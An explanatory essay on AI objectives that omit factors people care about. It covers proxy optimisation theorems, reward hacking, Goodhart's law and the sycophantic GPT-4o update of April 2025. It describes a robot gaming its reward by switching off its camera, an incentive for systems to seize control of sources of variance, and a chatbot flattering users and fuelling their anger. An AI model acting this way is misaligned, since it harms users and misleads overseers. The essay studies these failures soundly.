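# Whether an AI system's objective includes every factor that matters, and how designers can check

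## What a complete objective is

Suppose an AI assistant chooses someone's dinner using a score that its designer wrote to reward a low price and a short delivery time. The person cares about both, but also wants the food hot and would rather not eat the same dish two evenings in a row. The score omits temperature and variety, so the assistant may order the same cold dish every day and still score highly.

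A *factor* is an aspect of an outcome that can vary and that someone may care about, such as price, delivery time, temperature or variety. Formal papers call factors attributes. The *objective* is the rule that scores outcomes, and designers build or train the system to score highly on it. *True utility* is how good an outcome is for the people the system serves, counting everything they care about. Nobody can write down or measure true utility in full, so designers use an objective as a stand-in, or *proxy*, for it.

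*Optimisation* is the search for the outcome with the best score. In *Limits of Optimization*, Carissimo and Korecki (2023) define it as choosing, from a set *M* of possible objects, an object *x* such that *f*(*x*) ≥ *f*(*m*) for every *m* in *M*, where *f* is the objective. Both the scoring rule *f* and the set *M* of things it scores affect whether an objective is adequate.

An *omitted factor* is one that affects true utility but does not appear in the objective. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a world with *L* attributes that matter to a person, where the designer gives the system a proxy that depends on only *J* of them, with *J* smaller than *L*. In the dinner example, *L* is four and *J* is two. A *complete objective* omits no factor that could change the ranking of the outcomes the system can bring about.

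This example uses invented numbers to show how an omission changes a choice. The objective starts each meal at 20 points, then subtracts one point for each dollar of the price and one for each ten minutes of waiting. The user agrees with those deductions but would also subtract five points for a cold meal. If we ignore variety for now, three meals compare as follows.

| Meal | Price | Delivery | On arrival | Objective | True utility |
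|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noodle bar nearby | $11 | 20 min | Hot | 7 | 7 |
| Curry house nearby | $12 | 15 min | Hot | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Canteen across the city | $7 | 45 min | Cold | 8.5 | 3.5 |

The assistant orders from the canteen, which is the user's last choice.

### Four ways a factor fails to count

A cold dinner on the table does not prove that the objective omitted temperature. Three other faults produce the same dinner.

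The objective may include temperature but give it the wrong weight. If the designer deducts one point for a cold meal, the canteen's score drops to 7.5, which still beats the noodle bar. Any deduction below 1.5 points leaves the canteen ranked first.

The assistant may also be unable to perceive temperature. Its objective may contain the full five-point deduction, but if the restaurant listings don't show how warm the food will be, the assistant has to treat every meal alike. Carissimo and Korecki class this as a fault in the model, the representation of the world that the optimiser searches, separate from faults in the choice of objective.

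Finally, the assistant may have the information and not use it. Even if the listings include reviews that complain of cold food and the objective penalises cold food correctly, a trained assistant can still choose by price because price was enough to pick the better meal in nearly all its training examples. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) similarly separates accidents in which the designer specified the wrong objective from those in which the objective was right but the system learned from poor data or had too limited a model.

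An objective is incomplete in the strict sense only if it omits a factor that matters. Other faults can produce similar results, and a user who sees only the system's output cannot tell which fault is responsible. Each fault needs a different repair: a new term in the objective, a different number, a new source of data, or more training.

When an objective adds up weighted factors, leaving a factor out is mathematically the same as giving it a weight of zero. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) describes a robot that earns a reward for each room it cleans, and represents an overlooked room by a zero in the list of rewards. In practice, a missing factor differs greatly from a wrongly weighted one, because a designer or a learning algorithm can adjust the weights of listed factors but has nothing to adjust for a factor that nobody listed. The mathematician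 Norbert Wiener noticed this in the game-playing programs of his day. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) describes a checkers program that could go back over past games and find the weighting of its factors that best matched the games it had won. After 10 to 20 hours of this it could beat its programmer, though it still used the list of factors the programmer had written.

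### Completeness depends on the options

Suppose the assistant can order only from the two nearby restaurants, whose food always arrives hot. Adding temperature to the objective would not change any choice, because no meal would get a deduction and the noodles would still come first. The objective is therefore complete with respect to temperature. Then the delivery company adds couriers who cross the whole city, and the canteen becomes available. The objective is now incomplete, even though neither the objective nor what the user wants has changed.

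An assistant can also gain options by finding restaurants that its designer did not know about, negotiating a discount for food left over from lunch, or combining two orders into one slow trip. Each new ability can let a previously fixed factor vary, so an adequate objective can become inadequate as the system becomes more capable. Amodei and colleagues expect side effects to be much more likely in complex environments, where a system can disturb more things.

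An objective that leaves out variety can lead to the wrong choice even between the two nearby restaurants. The noodles score 7 every evening. A user who would take two points off for a repeated dish values the second evening's noodles at 5 and the curry at 6.5, but the assistant orders noodles again. The designer cannot fix this by adding another property of a single meal, because variety depends on the week's other meals. The objective would have to account for past orders.

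Skalse and colleagues give the dependence on options a precise form. They compare *policies*, a policy being a rule that settles what a system does in each situation. A proxy and a true reward are *hackable*, relative to a given environment and a given set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

*J*₁(π) < *J*₁(π′) and *J*₂(π) > *J*₂(π′),

where *J*₁ and *J*₂ are the average totals that a policy earns under each of the two rewards. In other words, the proxy and the true reward put some pair of policies in opposite orders.

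In their cleaning robot example, some omissions pass this test and others fail. The house has an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the owner values each clean room at 1. If the proxy rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but omits the kitchen, it never ranks a worse result above a better one. It is still incomplete, because cleaning the kitchen doesn't change its score. If the proxy rewards cleaning only the attic, it ranks a clean attic (worth 1 to the owner) above a clean bedroom and kitchen (worth 2).

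The harmless case stays harmless only while the robot's choices are all-or-nothing. If the robot can also decide by coin toss, its options include cleaning the attic half the time and always cleaning the kitchen. The proxy that omits the kitchen assigns these 0.5 and 0, while the owner assigns them 0.5 and 1, so their rankings conflict. Skalse and colleagues prove that when a system may choose among all policies, including random ones, a proxy never conflicts with the true reward only if it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does, or in the trivial cases where one of the two is constant. For a set of just two policies, the proxy's optimum and a reference policy, *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that the proxy it studies does not conflict with the true reward.

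*Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls this strict standard "clearly too restrictive", arguing that a useful definition should separate reasonable proxies from unrelated ones and state how low true reward must fall to count as failure. The criticism is fair in practice, because the system may never encounter a single pair of options that the proxy ranks in reverse, or the loss may be trivial. Completeness as defined here is similarly demanding, and a designer whose objective falls short of it still needs to know how much the shortfall matters.

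### Why the omission is silent

When the canteen becomes available, the assistant's score rises from 7 to 8.5 but true utility falls from 7 to 3.5, so anyone who monitors the assistant by its score sees an improvement.

When an objective omits a factor that matters, no step of the calculation fails, because the optimiser needs only a set of options and a rule that ranks them. Carissimo and Korecki make this point about click-through rates and content recommendations, where people apply optimisation to inaccurate models of society "because the mathematics of the optimization techniques does not break down". A variable outside the model may matter a great deal to the people affected, but it has no influence on the result, so nothing in the result shows that it is missing. A program that omits temperature still returns a meal, without the kind of error message that dividing by zero would produce.

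Early success can also make designers falsely confident that an objective is complete. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe an imaginary recommendation system whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but include only the first two in the proxy. At first, optimisation raises both the proxy and overall utility. Then overall utility levels off and falls while the proxy keeps rising. Skalse and colleagues cite earlier experiments with trained agents in which the true reward also rose at first, then suddenly collapsed. A designer who compared the score with the outcome only in the early phase would have seen them rise together.

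Evidence of the loss therefore has to come from outside the score, for instance from a user who complains, and that can take time. Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. Its production figures would look excellent throughout, but the owner goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsalable bottles before he learns that he should have halted production six months earlier.

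### From King Midas to "negative side effects"

King Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and he starved because his food turned to gold too. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call his wish an "incomplete" representation of what he wanted, because it left out being able to eat.

Wiener's 1960 article collected similar stories, including W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes on a talisman for £200. An official from the factory where his son works then reports that the machinery has killed the son and that the company is sending £200 as consolation. The wish specified the sum but not how it should arrive. Wiener thought such results were likely whenever two agencies foreign to each other work together and the communication of their purpose is "incomplete". He warned that if people cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, they had better be sure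 that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". He also described a machine that learns to wage nuclear war from war games. If the rules for winning the game do not match what the country wants, the machine may win on points while sacrificing everything else the country values, including its survival.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell stated the warning mathematically in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), his contribution to an online discussion of Lanier's *The Myth Of AI* (2014). He considered a system that optimises a function of *n* variables when the objective depends on only *k* of them. He wrote that such a system "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", and that if people care about one of those variables, the solution may be highly undesirable. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell later proved that, under certain conditions,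 optimisation drives every omitted factor to its minimum.

Russell wrote "often", which allows for exceptions. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a site for research on AI safety, accepts that the claim is likely to hold when the system pushes a listed variable to an unusual value, then considers an ordinary target. Suppose the objective is −(*v* − 15)², which peaks when *v* equals 15. When *v* is uncertain, the expected score is −(mean of *v* − 15)² minus the variance of *v*. Even if the mean is already 15, the system can raise its expected score by making *v* vary less. The post concludes that this gives the system an incentive to take control of whatever makes *v* fluctuate. An ordinary target therefore gives less protection than one might expect.

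Amodei and colleagues brought the problem into mainstream machine learning in 2016 under the name *negative side effects*. In their example, a designer rewards a robot only for moving a box across a room, and the robot knocks over a vase of water in its path because that is quicker. The designer can add a penalty for knocking over the vase, but the robot could also damage electrical sockets, walls and countless other things, and listing them all may not be feasible. An objective that covers only one aspect of a large environment gives no weight to the rest by default, so a system can do major damage elsewhere for even a tiny advantage in its task.

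*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* treats *reward hacking* as a separate problem from omitted factors. In its sense, a system hacks its reward when it finds a trick that satisfies the objective as written but not as intended. For example, a cleaning robot might switch off its camera so that it finds no mess. Skalse and colleagues use the term more broadly, for any case in which optimising an imperfect proxy leads to poor results by the true reward, including cases where the proxy omits a factor that matters.

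Side effects also raise the question of whose utility counts. *Be Considerate* (2021), which calls objectives that neglect side effects "incomplete", observes that a good effect for one agent may be bad for another. A food-delivery system's objective may include everything the diner wants and still omit the courier's safety. That omission makes the objective incomplete only if the system is supposed to serve the courier too.

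### The completeness axiom of decision theory

Decision theorists use "completeness" differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the axiom that for any two options *A* and *B*, an agent finds *B* at least as good as *A*, or *A* at least as good as *B*, or both. An agent can satisfy this axiom regardless of which factors it uses to compare the options.

The dinner assistant's objective satisfies the axiom because it gives each meal a number and any two numbers can be compared, but it omits temperature. Conversely, a person might list every factor that matters to her and still have preferences that violate the axiom, because she has no view on whether a hot, familiar dish is better than a lukewarm new one.

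People disagree about whether a rational person must satisfy the completeness axiom. In the encyclopedia's example, someone has to compare making two more people literate with letting two more people reach the age of sixty. Many philosophers hold that a rational person need not have a view on how such a pair compares. Economists who define preference as whatever a person chooses get completeness automatically, because they assume the person must choose something.

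The dispute matters for checking whether an objective is complete in the sense of omitting nothing, because that check compares the objective's ranking with the ranking by true utility and so assumes that the second ranking exists. If a user has no view on which of two meals is better, an objective that scores both still ranks them, and no list of factors would show whether that ranking is correct.

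## What optimisation does to a factor left out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that true utility ranks every outcome, and ask what happens to it when a system optimises only some of the factors that determine it. In their model, everything a person cares about draws on the same limited supply of resources, such as money, time or attention. Resources used for an omitted factor add nothing to the system's score, so the system can always raise its score by moving them to a factor in its objective.

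### The model

A state of the world is a list of *L* numbers, one for each attribute the person cares about. True utility *U* is continuous and strictly increasing in each attribute, so raising one while the others stay the same makes the person better off. The dinner assistant's price attribute therefore has to measure cheapness.

A constraint function *C*, also continuous and strictly increasing, measures the resources a state *s* requires, and only states with *C*(*s*) ≤ 0 are feasible. Each attribute *i* also has a lower bound *b*ᵢ, the worst value it can take. For instance, a delivered dinner cannot arrive colder than the air outside.

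The system's proxy depends on only *J* of the *L* attributes. The system starts from an initial state and changes the world gradually, through feasible states only, until the proxy approaches the highest value it can reach. The results depend on no other assumptions about the route, so they hold for any optimisation algorithm that succeeds.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give a numerical example of their imaginary recommendation system, whose proxy counts advertising revenue and engagement quality but omits content diversity and community well-being. The designers chose this proxy because revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure. True utility is the sum of all four values, and their squares can add up to at most 100, a limit that represents the user's limited attention and limited screen space. The system starts with a chronological or random ranking, so diversity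 and well-being are high at first. As the system optimises the proxy, true utility rises, then falls below its starting value. The same thing happens when the proxy consists of any other pair of the four attributes.

### Why omitted factors fall to their minimum

Theorem 1 of the paper shows that if a system optimising a proxy settles in a final state, every attribute the proxy omits is at its lower bound in that state. This holds for any proxy that is continuous and strictly increasing in the attributes it lists. The proof is by contradiction. If an omitted attribute were above its lower bound, the system could reach a state that scores higher on the proxy.

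1. Suppose the system has settled in a state where an omitted factor *k* is still above its minimum.
2. Lower *k* slightly, without going below the minimum. Because *C* is strictly increasing, the new state costs less, and some of the resource is now free.
3. The proxy does not depend on *k*, so the score is the same as before.
4. Spend the freed resource on a listed factor *j*. Because *C* is continuous, some small increase in *j* is affordable.
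5. The proxy is strictly increasing in *j*, so the score is now higher than in the supposedly final state. The system therefore had not reached its highest score, and would not have settled there.

The proof holds however much the person cares about *k*, so a factor that matters more than all the listed ones together still goes to its minimum. Russell warned that a system will often set unlisted variables to "extreme values". The proof adds that in this model the extreme is always the low end, because every attribute is a good thing that uses up resources.

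Theorem 1 is about the attributes and doesn't establish whether the person ends up worse off. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell write that the final state "may not even be suboptimal". Working out what the person loses requires comparing the gains in the listed factors with the losses in the omitted ones.

### The dinner assistant in numbers

The dinner assistant fits the same form. Suppose price, speed, temperature and variety each have a minimum of 0, true utility is their sum, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Each further point on a factor then uses more of that 100 than the last. Going from 2 to 3 uses 5, and going from 6 to 7 uses 13.

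The user's current dinners score 2 each for price and speed and 6 each for temperature and variety. These scores use 80 of the 100 units of resources, perhaps because nobody has compared restaurants carefully. The assistant's objective is the sum of the price and speed scores. Suppose the assistant first puts the 20 unused units into those two factors, then moves resources to them equally from temperature and variety.

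| Stage | Price and speed, each | Temperature and variety, each | Objective | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| Slack used up | 3.74 | 6 | 7.5 | 19.5 |
| Best possible for the user | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Further optimisation | 6 | 3.74 | 12 | 19.5 |
| Close to the maximum score | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| Full optimisation | 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

On this route the assistant reaches the best possible state and then moves past it. Most of the damage comes late, when raising the objective from 14 to 14.1, a gain of about 1%, lowers true utility from 16 to 14.1.

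Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell explain the turn from gain to loss using *sensitivity*, the utility that a factor yields for each extra unit of resource, or (∂*U*/∂*s*ᵢ) ÷ (∂*C*/∂*s*ᵢ). In the dinner example it equals 1/(2*s*ᵢ). At the start, a unit of budget adds about 0.25 to true utility if it goes to price and about 0.08 if it goes to temperature, so the user gains when the assistant moves budget from temperature to price. When price stands at 7 and temperature at 1, the same transfer adds 0.07 through price and loses 0.5 through temperature. The assistant still makes the transfer because its score doesn't count that loss.

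Suppose the designer runs a trial and asks users how they like their dinners. If the trial ends when the assistant has used up the slack, the objective has nearly doubled and true utility has risen from 16 to 19.5. Users are happier, and the food is as hot and as varied as before. This result is correct, but the trial covered only the period before the assistant needed to take anything from the omitted factors. A longer trial might not catch the problem either, because true utility is still 19.5 when the objective reaches 12.

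Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the objective includes the factors to which true utility is initially most sensitive, and the system wastes no resources, then near the starting state any increase in a suitably built proxy objective also increases true utility. A designer who lists the things users most want improved is therefore likely to see the objective work at first.

Experiments with trained models have produced the same rise and fall. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes a 2023 study in which a fixed "gold" reward model stood in for human judges. The researchers optimised a system against a proxy and tracked the gold score as the system's behaviour moved away from its starting point. The score rose roughly with the square root of that distance, then declined. Such experiments are better evidence for the shape of the curve than for Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's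 explanation of it, because the proxy is a learned reward model, not a list with known gaps.

Not every imperfect objective produces that curve. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites an analysis of methods that optimise a model's answers as it produces them. The analysis found that true reward could also improve throughout, decline immediately, or decline and then improve. The dinner assistant is an example of immediate decline. Once the canteen across the city was on the menu, the assistant's first change of order halved the value of the meal. Even a short trial would have revealed this fault, provided somebody asked the user about the meal.

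Once the designer notices, adjusting the weights on price and speed will not help. If the objective counts price double, full optimisation gives 8.94 for price, 4.47 for speed and a true utility of 13.4. Equal weights give 14.1, the highest final utility possible with an objective that includes only those two factors. Adding temperature to the objective raises final utility to 17.3, with three factors at 5.77 and variety at 0. This is better than the dinners the user started with, but worse than stopping when the slack ran out.

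### When the loss has no limit

In the dinner example the user can lose only so much, because temperature and variety stop at 0. Theorem 2 covers worlds in which an omitted factor can fall much further. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call optimisation *u-costly*, for a given level of utility *u*, if driving the proxy to its highest feasible value leaves true utility at *u* or below. They then prove that two statements are equivalent:

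- For every level *u*, the set of states with *C*(*s*) ≤ 0 and *U*(*s*) ≥ *u* is compact.
- For every level *u*, every continuous and strictly increasing proxy that omits an attribute, and every omitted attribute *k*, there is a number *B* such that optimisation is *u*-costly whenever the lower bound of *k* is below *B*.

When the compactness condition holds, optimisation will bring the person down to any given level of misery if some omitted factor can fall far enough.

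A set of states is *compact* if it contains its own edges and does not stretch to infinity. The condition ignores the lower bounds, so the states that the available resources allow always stretch to infinity, because letting factors get worse never uses up resources. Compactness therefore requires that true utility eventually drops below any chosen level along every path to infinity through these states, whatever the person receives in exchange. *Avoiding the Midas Touch* (2020), the supplement to the paper, says loosely that a world pushed too far in any direction becomes either infeasible or undesirable.

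The proof reuses the transfer from Theorem 1. If the set of feasible states with true utility of at least *u* is compact, the proxy has a maximum on that set. Shifting a little from the omitted factor *k* to a listed factor at that maximum raises the proxy further, so the new state must lie outside the set, where true utility is below *u*. A system that keeps raising the proxy will eventually pass the maximum, and from then on true utility stays below *u*. The transfer works only if *k* has room to fall, which is why the theorem includes a condition on the lower bound.

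An example from Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026) shows why the lower bound on an omitted factor matters. Someone cares about happiness *x* and beauty *y*, and true utility is *x* + *y*. A state is feasible if 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, and neither factor can go below 0. The best state has both at about 3.32, for a true utility of 6.64. Maximising a proxy that counts only happiness drives beauty to 0 and happiness to 4.25, so true utility is 4.25. If beauty could fall to −1, happiness would reach 4.29 and true utility would be 3.29. If beauty could fall to −10, happiness would rise only to 4.32, and true utility would be −5.68.

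Diminishing returns are the usual reason compactness holds. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that it holds if, as each factor grows, its sensitivity never rises and tends to zero, if *U* and *C* are both sums of separate terms, one for each factor, and if the marginal cost of each factor stays above some positive constant.

The paper's recommendation example fits Theorem 2 poorly, although the paper presents it as an instance. Squaring gives −5 and 5 the same cost, so the sum of squares is an increasing cost function only when no attribute is negative. If each attribute has a minimum of 0, the example falls under Theorem 1 and the loss plotted in the paper can occur, but true utility can never go below 0 and so cannot fall without limit.

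### Neth's objections and his two conditions

Neth, a philosopher, accepts Theorem 1 but doubts that Theorem 2 explains why optimising a proxy so often goes wrong, partly because the harm in Theorem 2 depends on the lower bounds. His happiness and beauty example meets the compactness condition, yet if both factors start at 2, optimising happiness alone raises true utility from 4 to 4.25. The lower bound on beauty prevents an overall loss.

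The compactness condition also excludes cases in which optimising a proxy does cause harm. Any utility function with a lowest possible value violates it, because every feasible state then has at least that much utility, including states in which some factor falls without limit, and the set of all feasible states is not compact. Neth shows how odd this is by passing the sum *x* + *y* through a sigmoid, a function that squeezes all numbers into the range between 0 and 1 without changing their order. The compactness condition then stops holding, even though the person ranks the states exactly as before, the best state is the same, and optimising a proxy that counts only happiness still drives the world to the same extreme.

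His objections matter in practice because most ordinary factors have a floor, a limit to how bad they can get. A ruined dinner wastes the price of the meal and an evening, but nothing more. Theorem 2 gives no reason to expect a loss for such a factor, and the question is whether its floor is low enough to do harm.

Neth proposes two conditions, the first of which is *Minimal Balance*. It holds if, in every feasible state where true utility is highest, at least one omitted factor is above its minimum. By Theorem 1, full optimisation of the proxy leaves all the omitted factors at their minimums, so under this condition it cannot end in one of the best states. Neth compares the factors to parties bargaining over a fixed sum. The proxy represents only some of the parties, and Minimal Balance means that a good settlement leaves something for at least one of the others.

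Optimisation can miss the best state and still improve on the starting one, so harm does not follow from Minimal Balance. *Actual Balance* holds if some omitted factor starts above its minimum and every feasible state with that factor at its minimum is worse than the starting state. By Theorem 1, the factor will reach its minimum, so full optimisation must then leave the person worse off than doing nothing. Neth's example is a university department that rewards its members for the number of papers they publish. The department may gain from accepting slightly less significant papers in exchange for many more of them, but no quantity of papers makes up for significance dropping to nothing.

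Three starting points for the dinner assistant illustrate the conditions. From each one, fully optimising price and speed leads to a true utility of 14.1.

| Start (price, speed, temperature, variety) | True utility at start | Minimal Balance | Actual Balance | Change for the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2, 2 | 8 | Holds | Fails | +6.1 |
| 2, 2, 6, 6 | 16 | Holds | Fails | −1.9 |
| 3.74, 3.74, 6, 6 | 19.5 | Holds | Holds | −5.3 |

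An assistant that optimises only price and speed helps someone whose dinners were poor in every respect but harms someone whose dinners were already good. Actual Balance fails for the user who starts at 16, because with temperature alone at 0, the other three factors could still bring true utility to 17.3. That user still ends up worse off, so Actual Balance is sufficient for harm but not necessary. Theorem 1 also implies harm under a weaker condition, that every feasible state with all the omitted factors at their minimums is worse than the start. The user who starts at 16 meets this condition, since the best such state is worth 14.1.

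Neth also distinguishes two measures of the damage. *Ideal proxy loss* is the gap between the best feasible state and the state that full optimisation of the proxy produces. For the dinner assistant, it is 5.9 from any starting state. *Actual proxy loss* is the gap between the starting state and the state that full optimisation produces, and it is negative when optimisation improves on the starting state. If the utility lost in finding out and optimising true utility would be less than the ideal proxy loss, doing so is better than using the proxy.

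The new conditions require less of true utility than compactness does. Minimal Balance requires only that some states count as best. Actual Balance requires an ordering of states but allows gaps, so the preferences of someone who has no view on how some outcomes compare can still satisfy it. Compactness depends on the size of the numbers attached to outcomes, and few people would claim their preferences come with such numbers.

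For a designer, though, the conditions explain failures better than they predict them. To check Actual Balance, a designer has to know which factors are missing and how bad it would be to lose them, and a designer who knew that could have listed them. Designers can still presume that if the present situation is tolerable partly because of things nobody measures, fully optimising what is measured is likely to make it worse.

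### Proxies that are not shortened lists

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proxies depend only on some of the factors that matter. Neth calls these *subset proxies* and points out that people also use other kinds. A proxy may include every factor but combine them in a simpler formula. For example, if true utility is α*x* + β*y* and nobody knows the weights α and β, a designer may use *x* + *y*. Theorem 1 doesn't apply to this proxy because it omits no factor. However, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) prove in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* that a proxy that includes every factor but gets the trade-offs between them wrong can also lead to bad outcomes.

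A proxy may also be something that nobody values for itself. Suppose a diner cares only about temperature and the assistant optimises speed, because quick deliveries have tended to arrive hot. Neth calls this a correlated proxy and observes that the proof of Theorem 1 still works, because it requires only the proxy, not true utility, to increase with the factors the proxy depends on. If a faster courier and an insulated box must both come out of the same delivery fee, the assistant will give up the box to pay for the courier, and temperature will fall to its minimum even though speed and warmth went together in all the past data.

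### When leaving a factor out does no harm

Every objective leaves something out, and often this harms nobody. Each step in the proof of Theorem 1 relies on an assumption that can fail, so those assumptions are the place to look for the exceptions.

Lowering an omitted factor helps the system only if it frees resources the system can use elsewhere. An assistant whose objective omits the politeness of its order confirmations saves no money or time by being rude, so optimisation gives it no reason to change them. But nothing in the objective keeps them polite either, so a later change made for another purpose could make them rude without anyone noticing.

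Economists have studied the case where factors compete for effort, using models of employees who have several tasks and earn bonuses for only some of them. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies one such model, by Holmström and Milgrom (1991), to AI systems. It argues that any optimised agent will put too little effort into the aspects of quality that its evaluation does not cover, and presents this as a structural result that holds for every training method. However, one of the paper's five axioms is that resources are finite, so the argument does not imply neglect of a quality that takes no effort away from the measured ones.

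An omitted factor can also compete with an included one and still be worth less than what must be given up to keep it. In another of Neth's examples, true utility is *x* + 2*y*, the feasible states are those with *x* + *y* ≤ 5, and the proxy includes only *y*. Moving a unit from *x* to *y* always loses 1 unit of true utility and gains 2, so the proxy and true utility reach their maximums in the same state, with *x* at its minimum. Minimal Balance and compactness both fail in this example. Such cases are harder to find when returns diminish, which they don't here.

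Leaving out a factor changes little if it rises with a listed factor throughout the range the system searches. Suppose a system that orders dinners has an objective that rewards speed but omits temperature. If dinners cool steadily on the way and the restaurants differ in nothing else that affects warmth, faster dinners are also warmer, and listing temperature would change few orders. But the link has to hold for the options the system ends up choosing, which may be far from those on which anyone observed it. If one kitchen hands over chilled dishes within two minutes, faster than all the others, the objective favours it for speed even though its food is cold.

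Several papers study what extreme selection does to the link between a measure and its goal, under the name of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure ceases to be a good one when it becomes a target. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the effect depends on the *tail* of the discrepancy between the measure and the goal (how common very large discrepancies are). They call the law weak when optimising the measure too far is useless for the goal, and strong when it does harm. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes the overall pattern. If extreme values are more common in the goal than in the discrepancy, most options with very high scores do serve the goal well, and optimisation remains useful. As extreme discrepancies become more common, the top scores go increasingly to options whose scores overstate their value.

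When an objective omits a factor, the score is off by whatever that factor would have added or subtracted. A factor that can change the value of a dinner by only half a point is unlikely to dominate the choice, but one that rarely matters and is occasionally disastrous may.

The correlation between a measure and a goal on ordinary options is a poor guide to how optimising the measure will affect the goal. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) considers cases where the goal may be related to the discrepancy between it and the measure. When the goal and the discrepancy both follow bell curves, the correlation between measure and goal falls towards zero among the highest-scoring options, but the expected value of the goal keeps rising, so a vanishing correlation doesn't prove harm. In a second scenario, where very large discrepancies are common and depend on the goal, the expected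 value of the goal falls to zero as optimisation increases.

Leaving out a factor may do little harm if optimisation is weak or heads in a direction that doesn't affect that factor. For example, an assistant that only picks the better of two or three nearby restaurants may never optimise past the point where everyone gains. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives conditions under which a sufficiently capable system pursuing a fixed objective defined by outcomes brings about a catastrophe. Under the same conditions, random or simple behaviour is safe, and a system with the right intermediate level of capability produces valuable results. Because the harm comes from competence, an objective can work well for years and then fail when a better optimiser replaces the old one.

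A training method that gradually moves a model towards higher-scoring outputs generally moves it away from those that score below its current average. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that if the proxy misjudges an output but still scores it below the average at the start of training, the mistake usually does no damage. For example, a cold dinner that is also expensive and slow to arrive may score higher than it should, but the assistant still won't order it. The exception is when the misjudged output was actually the best one available, because the model then learns to avoid it.

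### How soon the loss arrives

Theorem 1, on which Neth's conclusions under both of his conditions depend, describes the state in which a system finally settles. Theorem 2 describes what happens as the proxy approaches its highest feasible value. None of these results shows how long that takes. As Neth notes, nobody can derive a speed without further assumptions about the path the optimiser follows, and a user who deals with the assistant for one month may see only the improvement. He does not find this very reassuring, because it would be foolish to count on the failure appearing only after everyone is dead. He adds that developers already apply a great deal of optimisation to AI systems and will likely apply more.

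The dinner figures suggest that elapsed time is a poor guide. True utility falls back to its starting level only when the objective has reached 99% of its maximum. Two assistants with almost identical scores can therefore serve the same user very differently, because only the one that searches past that point leaves the user worse off than before.

In the model, the optimiser also causes every change in the world. In practice, a restaurant may refuse to send out cold food regardless of the assistant's objective, or a competitor may start offering better dishes at the same price, and either would keep an omitted factor above its minimum. Neth grants that a system's lack of control can prevent the failure in this way, but thinks it unwise to rely on it. Outside changes can just as easily make a proxy that used to work fail. They also make the failure harder to recognise, because a user whose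 dinners get worse cannot tell whether the assistant or the restaurant is to blame.

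## Deployed systems whose objectives left something out

The tables for the dinner assistant show true utility, so anyone can see where the gain turns into a loss. A company running a real system has only the objective and whatever else it decided to measure. A chatbot update, a program that selects patients for extra care, and Twitter's feed all did well on such measurements but left out something that mattered to the people they served.

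### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI uses reinforcement learning in the last stage of training the models behind its chatbot, ChatGPT. The model writes answers, a set of *reward signals* rates them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the signals cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether users like them, and whether they follow the Model Spec, the company's description of how its models should behave. These signals and their weights form the training objective. For an update to GPT-4o that finished rolling out on 25 April 2025, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers.

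The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the episode explains that sycophantic models may tailor their answers to look better to human evaluators without improving the answers.

OpenAI believes that its primary reward signal had been holding sycophancy in check, and that the changes in the update together weakened that signal's influence. That is closer to weighting a factor wrongly than to leaving it out. The clearer omission was in the criteria for choosing which model to release, since none of OpenAI's pre-release evaluations measured sycophancy. Picking the highest scorer from a set of candidates is also optimisation. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation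 that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, report that engineers made many versions of the update, kept the handful with the best intelligence and safety scores, and tried those on users. Users preferred the answers from a version known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily.

A few days before that detailed account, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* had explained more briefly that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A thumbs-up records how one answer struck someone at that moment, but no single rating shows whether months of agreement are good for that person.

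The update passed nearly every check. It generally did well in *offline evaluations*, which use fixed sets of test questions on subjects such as maths, coding and personality. It also did well in the *A/B test*, in which OpenAI gives a new model to a small number of users and looks at their ratings, preferences and usage. The safety evaluations that could block a release dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. However, some staff who had spent time talking to the model said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impression against the positive results, released the update, and later called that decision wrong.

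Users complained right away. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe one who mockingly asked ChatGPT whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea. It replied that the idea had potential. On the night of Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with each conversation, and on Monday it started restoring an earlier version of the model. It then began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good.

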